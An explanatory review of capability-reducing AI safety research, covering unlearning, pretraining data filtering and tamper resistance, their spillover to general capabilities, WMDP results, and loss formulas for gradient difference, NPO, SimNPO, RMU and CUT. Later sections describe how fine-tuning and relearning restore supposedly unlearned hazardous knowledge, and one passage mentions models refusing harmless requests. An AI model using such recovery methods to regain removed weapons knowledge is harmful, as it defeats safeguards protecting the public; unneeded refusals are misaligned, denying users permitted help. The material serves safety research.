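# Capability-reducing safety research as differential progress: unlearning, data filtering and tamper resistance under automation

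## What would make safety research differential progress?

Capability-reducing safety research tries to make a model less capable in a chosen domain, usually one where its help could contribute to a weapon. There are three main methods. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, hazard filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from the data before training, and tamper-resistant safeguards make the knowledge hard to restore. Much other safety research tries to make models behave better, which often makes them more capable products too. Research that only removes abilities seems to avoid this side effect. If it does, research agents (AI systems that propose, run and evaluate experiments with little human help) could do a great deal of it without speeding up AI in general.

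### From technology policy to AI safety

The principle behind that hope is differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. He argued that technologies with large commercial potential are difficult to ban because many countries could develop them and surveillance is limited. With the most destructive technologies, a single breach of the ban could cause an existential catastrophe. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. The order matters because once many parties share a technology, it is extremely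 hard to stop it spreading further. On this view, developments that help attack and defence equally are roughly neutral for security.

Bostrom's list of technologies to accelerate included superintelligence, because it could help against the other dangers. Later versions of the idea apply it to AI itself. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) describe how a government or funder could manage a portfolio of technologies by delaying those that raise a given risk and advancing defensive, safety or substitute technologies ahead of them. They name AI and synthetic biology as promising fields for this, provided that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry broadens the idea to include speeding up any progress that reduces risk and slowing any progress that increases it. Within AI,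 differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the risk, so research has to be judged by how much it advances safety relative to capabilities, not by its safety gain alone.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives two examples of how safety research can raise capabilities. Training a language model on what users prefer looks like a way to align it with human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training also makes the model more capable in general. Truthfulness research can do the same, because truthfulness consists of accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty, and improving accuracy is itself a capability gain. Bigger and better pretraining also improves several safety measures, so a safety score can go up without anybody having done safety work. But greater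 capability does not by itself make a model safer. In an example from the textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities*, a stronger language model avoids more harmful answers but may also become better at deceiving people.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call these side effects "capabilities externalities". Here, "spillover" has a slightly broader meaning, covering any increase in general AI capability, or in access to it, that results from safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report a method's effect on both its safety metric and ordinary measures of ability, and count as a safety gain only the improvement beyond what would have happened anyway. Some researchers object that they can't study certain long-term safety problems without stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build those models without safety researchers' help, and that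 many neglected safety problems don't require them.

### One model, one subject to lose

A developer might want a language model to lose dual-use virology, which is used to develop vaccines but can also help someone make a pathogen, and keep the rest of biology. The finished model should still explain cell division or inheritance to a student, but it should be useless to someone who wants to make a virus spread more easily.

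Such a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, in which the developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of text, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully. For a sense of scale, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, without trying to compete with the best models of that size.

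Hazard filtering happens earlier than any of this. The developer searches the corpus for documents that teach dual-use virology, removes them and pretrains on the rest, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The hard part is deciding which of hundreds of millions of unsorted documents to remove. A filter that drops every page containing the word "pathogen" also removes a good deal of ordinary medicine, while a lenient filter leaves enough hazardous material for the model to learn from. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out that filtering has to catch almost every document that contributes to an ability, and that a developer who finds the ability still present after training must pay for another training run.

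Unlearning starts from a finished model that has already learned virology. It needs a forget set of data, on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which it should stay the same. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers as the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They fine-tuned the model to change its internal activity on the forget set but not on the retain set. The model kept its college biology but lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues attributed this to the retain set, because general encyclopedia text does not specify exactly which virology to keep.

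Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to keep working after a model's weights are released. A company that keeps its weights closed runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and block answers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who wants virology knowledge from the model can fine-tune it on virology papers. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes, which researchers measure in training steps, amount of text or computing time. Several techniques can aim at it, and O'Brien and colleagues use filtering. When they wrote, they judged that existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

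### Reading the scores

Two multiple-choice tests recur throughout this research. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues, has about 4,000 questions written by experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, the test covers knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. One biology question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know. The other test, MMLU, measures general knowledge in 57 subjects, including law, history and several kinds of biology.

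Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Ideally, an intervention lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose its knowledge of one with little change in the average. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge the model should keep. They exclude MMLU's virology questions from that group because those questions overlap too much with WMDP.

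Some evidence supports the proxy. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But a model can easily gain points without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan.

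A low score alone also doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or just withholds it. Some training changes what a model tends to do (its propensity) but not what it can do (its knowledge). A model trained to refuse dangerous questions about virology still has the knowledge to answer them. Siddiqui and colleagues argue on these grounds that controlling capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one, which doesn't work on a model that lacks the knowledge to answer.

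A second distinction is between removing knowledge, such as virology, from a model and suppressing it, which leaves it in the model but keeps it from showing in ordinary use. Either can produce a WMDP score of 25%. One way to tell them apart is a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly and measures how fast the score recovers. If it rises much faster than it would in a model that never had the knowledge, the knowledge was probably still there. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, training on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences mostly suppresses knowledge. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove it, though recent evidence casts doubt on whether unlearning does. Much of the safety side of the ratio depends on whether the knowledge is actually removed, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

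### Five routes of spillover

Capability-reducing research would advance capabilities directly if, for example, a model without dual-use virology were better at mathematics or coding than the version with it. This is the easiest route to check, because it only requires comparing the two models on general tests. Capability-reducing work also looks safest on this route, because it aims to produce a model that lacks one capability and is otherwise unchanged.

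The methods could matter more than the models they produce. A classifier that picks out virology papers might, if trained on other labels, pick out the text that best teaches a model to reason. A technique that finds the weights holding a fact might also be used to write a new fact there or to remove a safeguard. These uses would not show up in the test scores of a model trained without virology papers.

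Measurements are a third route. To show that knowledge is gone, a researcher has to try hard to elicit it, and developers also want to elicit the best performance a model is capable of for their products. Data assembled for removing knowledge can also be used, with little change, to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP forget set, which Li and colleagues had assembled for deleting knowledge, as the attacker's training text, some 305 million tokens over two passes. This was a sensible way to test a safeguard.

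Suppose a laboratory improves its research agents so that they can run unlearning experiments. The agents get better at planning tests, repairing training code and interpreting failed runs. Almost none of that skill is specific to unlearning, so the same agents could later work on making pretraining cheaper.

The last route is through release decisions. A developer who believes that nobody can restore a model's virology knowledge may publish weights that it would otherwise have kept, which also gives everyone the model's other abilities. More people then have a capable model, though the best model in the world is no better than before. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a closely related worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security and so brings deployment forward. In 2022 they treated this mostly as something to guard against later, because many companies had no credible safety effort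 that could falsely reassure them. It is debatable whether wider access is a drawback at all. O'Brien and colleagues credit open models with benefits for transparency, research and the spreading of power.

### What automation changes

With human researchers, small spillovers can stay small because the research is slow. Agents remove that limit, and capability-reducing work looks well suited to them because the goal is to lower a score on the targeted capability while maintaining a score on the others. Those scores may stop measuring what they were meant to measure once an agent optimises them. Faster research multiplies both the intended gain and the spillover.

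Suppose a human team produces 10 units of safety a year, with 2 units of general capability as spillover. Agents then make the same programme ten times as productive, and it yields 100 units of safety and 20 of capability. The ratio of safety to capability is still 5 to 1, but the spillover has grown tenfold.

Judged by the ratio alone, the automated programme is as good as the human one, and larger. That judgement is harder to accept if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If that level is 10 units above today's, the human team's spillover stays well below it, but the agents' spillover exceeds it. The 100 units of safety might be ample protection by then, or they might protect against the wrong thing. There would also be less time for legislation and international agreements, which would still move at human speed.

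The fixed ratio is an assumption. Agents could quickly run out of valuable unlearning results to find while the tools they built along the way kept gaining other uses, and the ratio would then get worse with scale. If the spillover were zero, however, multiplying it by ten would do no harm.

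## Why might removing abilities spill over less than other safety research?

Capability removal looks like the kind of safety work most likely to come close to zero spillover. At full strength, the case for it goes like this:

1. General progress makes the problem worse. A model that knows more about everything also knows more about dangerous subjects, so nobody can improve its hazard score just by making it more capable.
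2. Success produces a weaker model. If the work goes well, the model loses its dual-use virology and gains nothing elsewhere.
3. A developer racing for capability has little use for that model, or for the methods that produced it.
4. Research agents could therefore do a great deal of removal research without speeding up AI in general.

If a rival laboratory copied a better method of training on user preferences, its chatbot would become a better product, whereas copying a better method of unlearning virology would make its chatbot know less virology. The argument depends both on how hazard scores change as models become more capable, for which there is good data, and on whether capability researchers could use methods for removing abilities, for which there is much less.

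### How safety scores move with capability

The data comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. If larger models do better on a safety benchmark because they are larger, a company can advertise ordinary scaling as safety work.

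They first built a single score for general capability, using the results of 26 chat models and 27 base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned for conversation) on twelve ordinary tests, including MMLU, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC1, the weights for the twelve tests that make the models' weighted totals vary the most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total, which for model i is the i-th entry of B · PC1. Among the chat models, scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score captured 70.8% of the variation in test results among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so it is reasonable to treat general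 capability as a single quantity here.

For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the same models by safety, with a higher score always meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical, −100% when one is the reverse of the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computing used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

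| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
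| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP chemistry | Lacks hazardous chemistry knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Lacks hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP biology | Lacks hazardous biology knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

*Results for chat models.*

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave preference training and truthfulness as their two examples of spillover, and scores on the benchmarks for both rise steeply with capability. So do scores on GPQA, which researchers use to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues argue that many scalable oversight methods are really ways of getting more questions right. About half the safety benchmarks in their study were closely tied to general capability or training compute.

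Safety scores on the three parts of WMDP instead fall as general capabilities rise, and the correlation is slightly stronger among base models, between −88.4% and −92.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaponization benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing. This is an advantage for automated research, because an agent told to make a model safer on WMDP will fail if it makes the model more knowledgeable, whereas doing so can raise a TruthfulQA score. Likewise, a funder who pays for less hazardous knowledge can't end up with a bigger model presented as the result.

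The study also gives a reason to work on hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. Hazardous knowledge gets worse, but so does sycophancy, and jailbreak resistance at least doesn't improve with capability. Removal therefore isn't the only kind of safety research that meets this criterion.

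The main analysis covered only open models released by 2024, and much stronger ones exist now. The correlation could be weaker among today's best models, if only because most of them might score near the top of WMDP. The figures also show only the default case, in which nobody has removed hazardous knowledge. If developers widely adopted removal, the correlation would weaken because capable models would lack that knowledge too.

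### What the correlation leaves open

For most areas of safety, Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments for and against working on each one, to show how unreliable such arguments are. They skip this for weaponization, writing that the topic is about restricting capabilities and so "obviously has a negative correlation with capabilities".

WMDP's negative correlation with capability is limited evidence, because the benchmark tests knowledge and then inverts the score. Without the inversion, accuracy on WMDP as a whole correlates with capability at 88.6% among chat models, slightly more than accuracy on MMLU does (83.2%). If MMLU were inverted and called a safety benchmark, its correlation would be −83.2% and it would pass by the same standard. The correlation is negative because the benchmark counts ignorance as safe. That is sensible for weapons knowledge, but the minus sign carries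 no information about the research that produces the ignorance.

A more basic problem is that Ren and colleagues calculated the correlation from ordinary released models, so nothing that removal researchers invent can change it. Suppose a team builds a classifier to find virology papers, and the same classifier, with different labels, makes pretraining twice as efficient. That spillover would be enormous, but the correlation for WMDP biology would still be −87.5%.

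A post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, keeps the two issues apart. For each area of safety research, it asks how much general progress would help with the problem, and then, separately, how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. The correlation bears only on the first question. And the post's own answers show that one is a poor guide to the other:

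- General progress helps a model make moral decisions, because a model that understands the world better can apply moral principles better. Yet the post judges that researchers can readily avoid spillover here if they don't train on everyday preferences.
- There is little evidence that general progress makes models more honest, and it may make deception more effective. Yet lie detection could uncover knowledge that a model doesn't normally show, which might help someone draw more advanced abilities out of it.
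- General progress barely helps models withstand adversarial inputs. In vision, most defences don't improve ordinary accuracy either, but for language models, training on difficult examples written by people does seem to improve general ability.

Honesty research is a particularly awkward case for the argument that removing abilities spills over less, because removal researchers also have to search for hidden knowledge, to check that it is gone. Methods could also spill over through shared data tools, knowledge editing and better research agents. A falling WMDP score is not evidence against any of these routes. To settle the matter, someone would have to track whether teams working on pretraining or products adopt the methods.

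### The half of the score that measures capability

The easiest way to make a model score as safe on WMDP is to make it bad at everything. In Ren and colleagues' sample, the weakest models tend to score as the safest. No developer wants safety of that kind, so removal research also needs to measure whether the model keeps its other abilities. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this part of the goal of unlearning. They require that performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set stay the same, and they call this locality. Researchers usually check it with standard tests of language modelling, instruction-following and world knowledge.

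Removal methods are also scored on how much general ability the model keeps, using ordinary capability tests such as MMLU, which is one of the twelve tests behind the capabilities score. A better result means less capability only on the hazard score, WMDP. Once several methods can reduce WMDP to the level of guessing, the better method is the one that preserves more of the model's general ability.

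This is perhaps not very worrying for unlearning, because the best possible result on the retain side is the original model's score. Li and colleagues' method slightly lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, and a perfect method would only have avoided that loss. But work on avoiding such losses may also teach researchers how to change one part of a model without disturbing the rest, which is useful to anyone who updates a commercial model. Filtering has no such ceiling, since the developer trains a new model from scratch and a better choice of data could make it stronger than the unfiltered one.

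Progress on the retain side also makes removal practical. Hendrycks and Mazeika list the cost of safety features among the factors that affect a technology's safety, because designers are more likely to include cheap ones. A removal method that also took away a tenth of the model's general ability would probably not be used outside research. So some of the research that does most for safety targets performance on an ordinary capability test.

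If a racing developer has little use for removal, there is no spillover by that route, but there may be no adoption either. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote describes the same difficulty with power-averseness, which means training models not to gain more power than they need. Like removal, power-averseness works against capability by default because it restricts what a model can do, and general progress probably makes the problem harder. According to the post, there is therefore little danger of spillover. But the post also lists as a large obstacle that such models could be less valuable commercially, and especially in war, so militaries may not want them. A company might still remove virology knowledge to satisfy a regulator or avoid liability, but then the safety gain depends on the regulator, and a rival outside the regulator's reach would not have to remove anything.

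### A separate goal, but not separate methods

Siddiqui and colleagues' distinction between capability control and alignment offers another defense of the claim that removing abilities differs from other safety research. Their 2026 position paper defines capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model can do, so that nobody can elicit a forbidden capability in normal use or in an attack. These limits apply in every context, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits even in a classroom. If Siddiqui and colleagues are right, capability control might also avoid what makes preference training spill over, since it aims to enforce a prohibition rather than please users.

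They divide the available methods into three layers:

- **Data.** Developers can filter the training corpus, build a smaller one around the capabilities they want, or generate synthetic text.
- **Learning.** Developers can change the model itself. They can train it to refuse, train it on human preferences, unlearn what it knows, train it against a simulated attacker, edit particular parameters or steer its internal activity as it runs.
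- **System.** Developers can put controls around the finished model: standing instructions, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and rules about which information may influence which actions.

Much of this list can also be used to build a better product. Preference training, in the learning layer, is the standard example of safety work that raises capability. In the data layer, choosing a small, high-quality corpus for the abilities one wants is a common way to improve a model after pretraining. Siddiqui and colleagues say that developers can readily adapt many alignment methods for capability control. Even quite distinct goals can share the same tools, so the separation they argue for doesn't settle whether the research spills over. The argument that it spills over less has to be about a narrower set of methods, mainly unlearning, hazard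 filtering and tamper resistance, rather than capability control as a whole.

Siddiqui and colleagues offer some support for the idea that capability control makes models less attractive. The "alignment tax" is the time, computing power and performance that developers give up to make a model safe. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control causes most of the loss in performance, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. They present this as a conjecture, because developers usually train for alignment and control at the same time, so their effects on performance are hard to separate.

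They also describe four open problems, which suggest where further research would go. Researchers can't yet certify that a capability is absent, only that they failed to find it. Users of open-weight models can switch off system-level controls and undo much of the learning layer's effect by fine-tuning, so the training data is the most robust place to intervene. Dual-use knowledge has no clear boundary. Finally, a model may be able to recover removed knowledge by combining harmless facts it still has.

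All of these require more than lowering a model's WMDP score. Researchers need stronger elicitation methods to certify that a capability is absent. They also need finer tools for sorting data and finding knowledge inside a model, so that they can separate the dangerous part of virology from the rest. The idea that removal research only makes models weaker fits the early experiments better than it fits this agenda.

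Siddiqui and colleagues also answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove piece by piece. They accept that perfect removal is difficult but say making dangerous knowledge harder to obtain is still worthwhile, since most attackers have limited resources. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful. They think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where the task is to delete specific records, and faces severe limits as a way to control capabilities. If they are right, removal could spill over very little and still have a poor ratio of safety gain to spillover, because the gain would also be small.

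### Has anyone ranked safety research by spillover?

Very few researchers seem to have rated areas of safety research for spillover. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote comes closest, but it rates only importance, neglectedness and tractability, and discusses spillover without rating it. Its judgements are also not independent of the other evidence, because Hendrycks co-wrote *Safetywashing* as well, and several of his co-authors on that paper, including Alexander Pan and Alice Gatti, helped to create WMDP. A larger exercise, *Expert Survey*, collected the views of 53 specialists on 105 areas of AI safety and security research and ranked the areas by importance and tractability. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological and chemical weapons, ranked among the most promising, but an area can do well on both scales and still spill over heavily.

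Some researchers think spillover would be a bad basis for ranking safety research. They argue that a small delay in AI progress isn't worth giving up a realistic approach to safety, and that a field that avoided everything useful to capability researchers would have to give up some of its best work. One can accept this and still prefer removal when the safety gain is equal, but it is a reason not to choose removal only because it spills over less.

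Another advantage of removal research, though a mixed one, is that it might be among the first kinds of safety research that AI agents can do well. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts, with low confidence, that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. Removal research has both features, because an agent can run an unlearning method, test the model for both the targeted ability and general capabilities, and try again. But an agent that is good at this loop would also be good at using it to improve general capabilities alone.

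## How does unlearning work, and does it remove knowledge or hide it?

Each turn of that loop is ordinary fine-tuning, in which training gradually reduces a number called the loss. For unlearning, the developer defines a loss that falls when the model gets worse on the forget set and stays good on the retain set. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, most methods of this kind minimise a weighted sum of a forget term and a retain term. Some also penalise moving the weights too far from their starting values. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

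### Making the forget set less probable

Write θ for all the model's weights and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to a passage y after the text x. Pretraining reduces the quantity −log p_θ(y | x), which is small when the model expects the passage and large when it doesn't. Let F(θ) be the average of this quantity over the forget set and R(θ) its average over the retain set. Gradient difference minimises

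L(θ) = −F(θ) + α · R(θ)

where α is the weight on the retain set. At each step, the training program takes some text from both sets, works out how a small change to each weight would affect L, and changes the weights so that L falls. Because of the minus sign, virology papers become less probable, while the second term keeps encyclopedia text about as probable as before. With α = 0, only the forget term remains, and the method is called gradient ascent.

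The weakness is that −F(θ) has no lower limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Training can therefore keep reducing L by making virology papers less probable, and the weights keep changing. Barez and colleagues warn that gradient ascent on all the weights also disrupts unrelated knowledge and, in the worst case, makes the model collapse.

The forget term can make a model much worse than random guessing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had learned English and Korean, and used gradient difference to unlearn Korean. After 100 steps, the loss on Korean text had risen from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English had barely changed. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4, so the model typically gave the correct next token billions of times less probability than a uniform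 guess would.

### A push that fades

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) limits the damage by adapting direct preference optimisation, a common way to train chat models. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the one people preferred more probable relative to the one they rejected. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats every forget-set passage as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one.

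Let p_0(y | x) be the probability that the original model gave to the passage, and let r = p_θ(y | x) / p_0(y | x). This ratio is 1 at the start and shrinks as unlearning proceeds. NPO minimises

L(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. When r reaches 0, so does the loss, and it can't fall any further. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower limit with making unlearning more stable.

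Differentiating the formula shows that each passage pushes the weights in the same direction as under gradient ascent, but with the strength multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 by the time the passage is a hundred times less probable than at the start, so the passage then barely changes the weights. With a smaller β, the push fades more slowly, and as β approaches 0, the method approaches gradient ascent.

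A later paper, *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), argues that the comparison with the original model biases NPO and makes it less effective. The formula suggests why. Since r is 1 for every passage at the start, NPO pushes equally hard on a passage that the model knows by heart and on one that it barely knows. The simplified version, SimNPO, drops the original model. Let m be the average log-probability per token of the passage under the current weights. SimNPO minimises

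L(θ) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + e^(β·m + γ)) over the forget set

The push is now strongest on passages to which the model still assigns the highest probability. A larger margin γ makes the push last longer. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as needing neither a reference model nor an explicit retain term. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO beats NPO on WMDP and two other benchmarks and resists relearning better.

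### Scrambling what the model computes

Gradient difference and NPO both act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts earlier. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. Write h_θ(x) for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the text x, and h_0(x) for the original model's activations at the same place. RMU picks a random direction u at the start, keeps it fixed, and minimises

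L(θ) = average of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² over the retain set

Here ‖ ‖² is squared distance, c sets how far along u the target lies, and α is again the weight on the retain set. The forget term pulls the activations for every virology paper towards one meaningless point, so the later layers receive nothing useful. The retain term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

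RMU comes from Li and colleagues, whose WMDP paper also describes a less random version called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They give the original model one prompt that calls it a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and another that calls it an expert. They subtract the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction that is meant to represent not knowing the subject. CUT moves the activations for hazardous text in that direction. The method also needs few computing resources, because they measured the loss at a single layer and changed the weights only in that layer and the two before it. This let them unlearn on a model with 34 billion parameters.

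Barez and colleagues describe another approach, which is to train a copy of the model further on the forget set, work out how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original model. Circuit breaking, which also works on activations, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, are meant mainly to make a safeguard harder to defeat.

### What the first WMDP models lost

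Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to give researchers a common test for such methods. They began with threat models, which describe the steps of an attack. In biology, these run from choosing and designing an agent to building, testing and releasing it. In cybersecurity, an attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and keeps control undetected. Li and colleagues put the most weight on writing the exploit, because it often takes the most skill and people with much less skill can use the finished product.

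Academics and consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each step, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The 4,157 questions cost over $200,000 to develop. Most concern offensive knowledge, because removing knowledge of biosafety procedures would make a model less useful without making it safer.

For the unlearning runs, Li and colleagues trained on the biology papers and on cybersecurity documents from GitHub, the code-hosting site, not on the questions themselves. A low score should therefore reflect a loss of ability in the subject rather than on particular questions, although the question writers had drawn on the same biology papers.

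| Model | Unlearning method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | None | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

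*Results from Li and colleagues. LLMU, SSD and SCRUB are earlier unlearning methods. Guessing scores 25%.*

RMU does about as well as CUT. In the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, RMU lowered the score on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9% and the score on MMLU from 58.1% to 57.1%, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The older methods either left most of the hazardous knowledge accessible or reduced general ability far more. RMU was therefore a large improvement on the two scores that an automated researcher would most likely optimise.

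As with introductory virology, Zephyr-7B did much worse on MMLU's computer security questions after unlearning, though it kept its college computer science. Li and colleagues collected harmless virology and computer security texts, which might protect this knowledge if included in the retain set, but found that CUT worked better with unrelated encyclopedia articles. Text too close to the forget set could reteach the model the hazardous knowledge it was supposed to lose.

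In cybersecurity, the same imprecision hurts the people who defend computer systems. Barez and colleagues say that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to avoid them in new situations. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### Testing for hidden facts

Li and colleagues offered evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. On two sample questions, the search got the answers out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven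 hours of computing.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a linear probe can miss information that is still in the weights. An unlearning method that scrambles activations will defeat a probe that reads them, even if the weights still contain the information. Relearning tests are ambiguous for a different reason. If an unlearned model recovers after 200 steps of retraining on virology, the retraining may have restored access to knowledge still in the weights or taught it afresh.

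Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the model's weights no longer contain any information about it. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should contain no clue whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

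Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. They unlearn all of the facts.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions in each dataset.
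4. They test it on the other 157, which the retraining never mentioned.

The model is retrained on other facts, so retraining can't teach it the facts in the final test. If it gets those right, they must still have been in the weights, and retraining undid whatever was hiding them.

Deeb and Roger ran this mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts had appeared in the model's pretraining data and came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and WMDP. Because many WMDP questions overlap, they filtered 3,260 of them down to 785. They counted only unlearning runs that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

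The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sources. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Even allowing for guessing, most of the supposedly unlearned facts were still in the model.

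Stronger unlearning didn't fix this on the historical dates. Deeb and Roger turned up RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. So the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why the facts survived.

They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Those birthdays had to be intact in the first half because unlearning had not changed it, but accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

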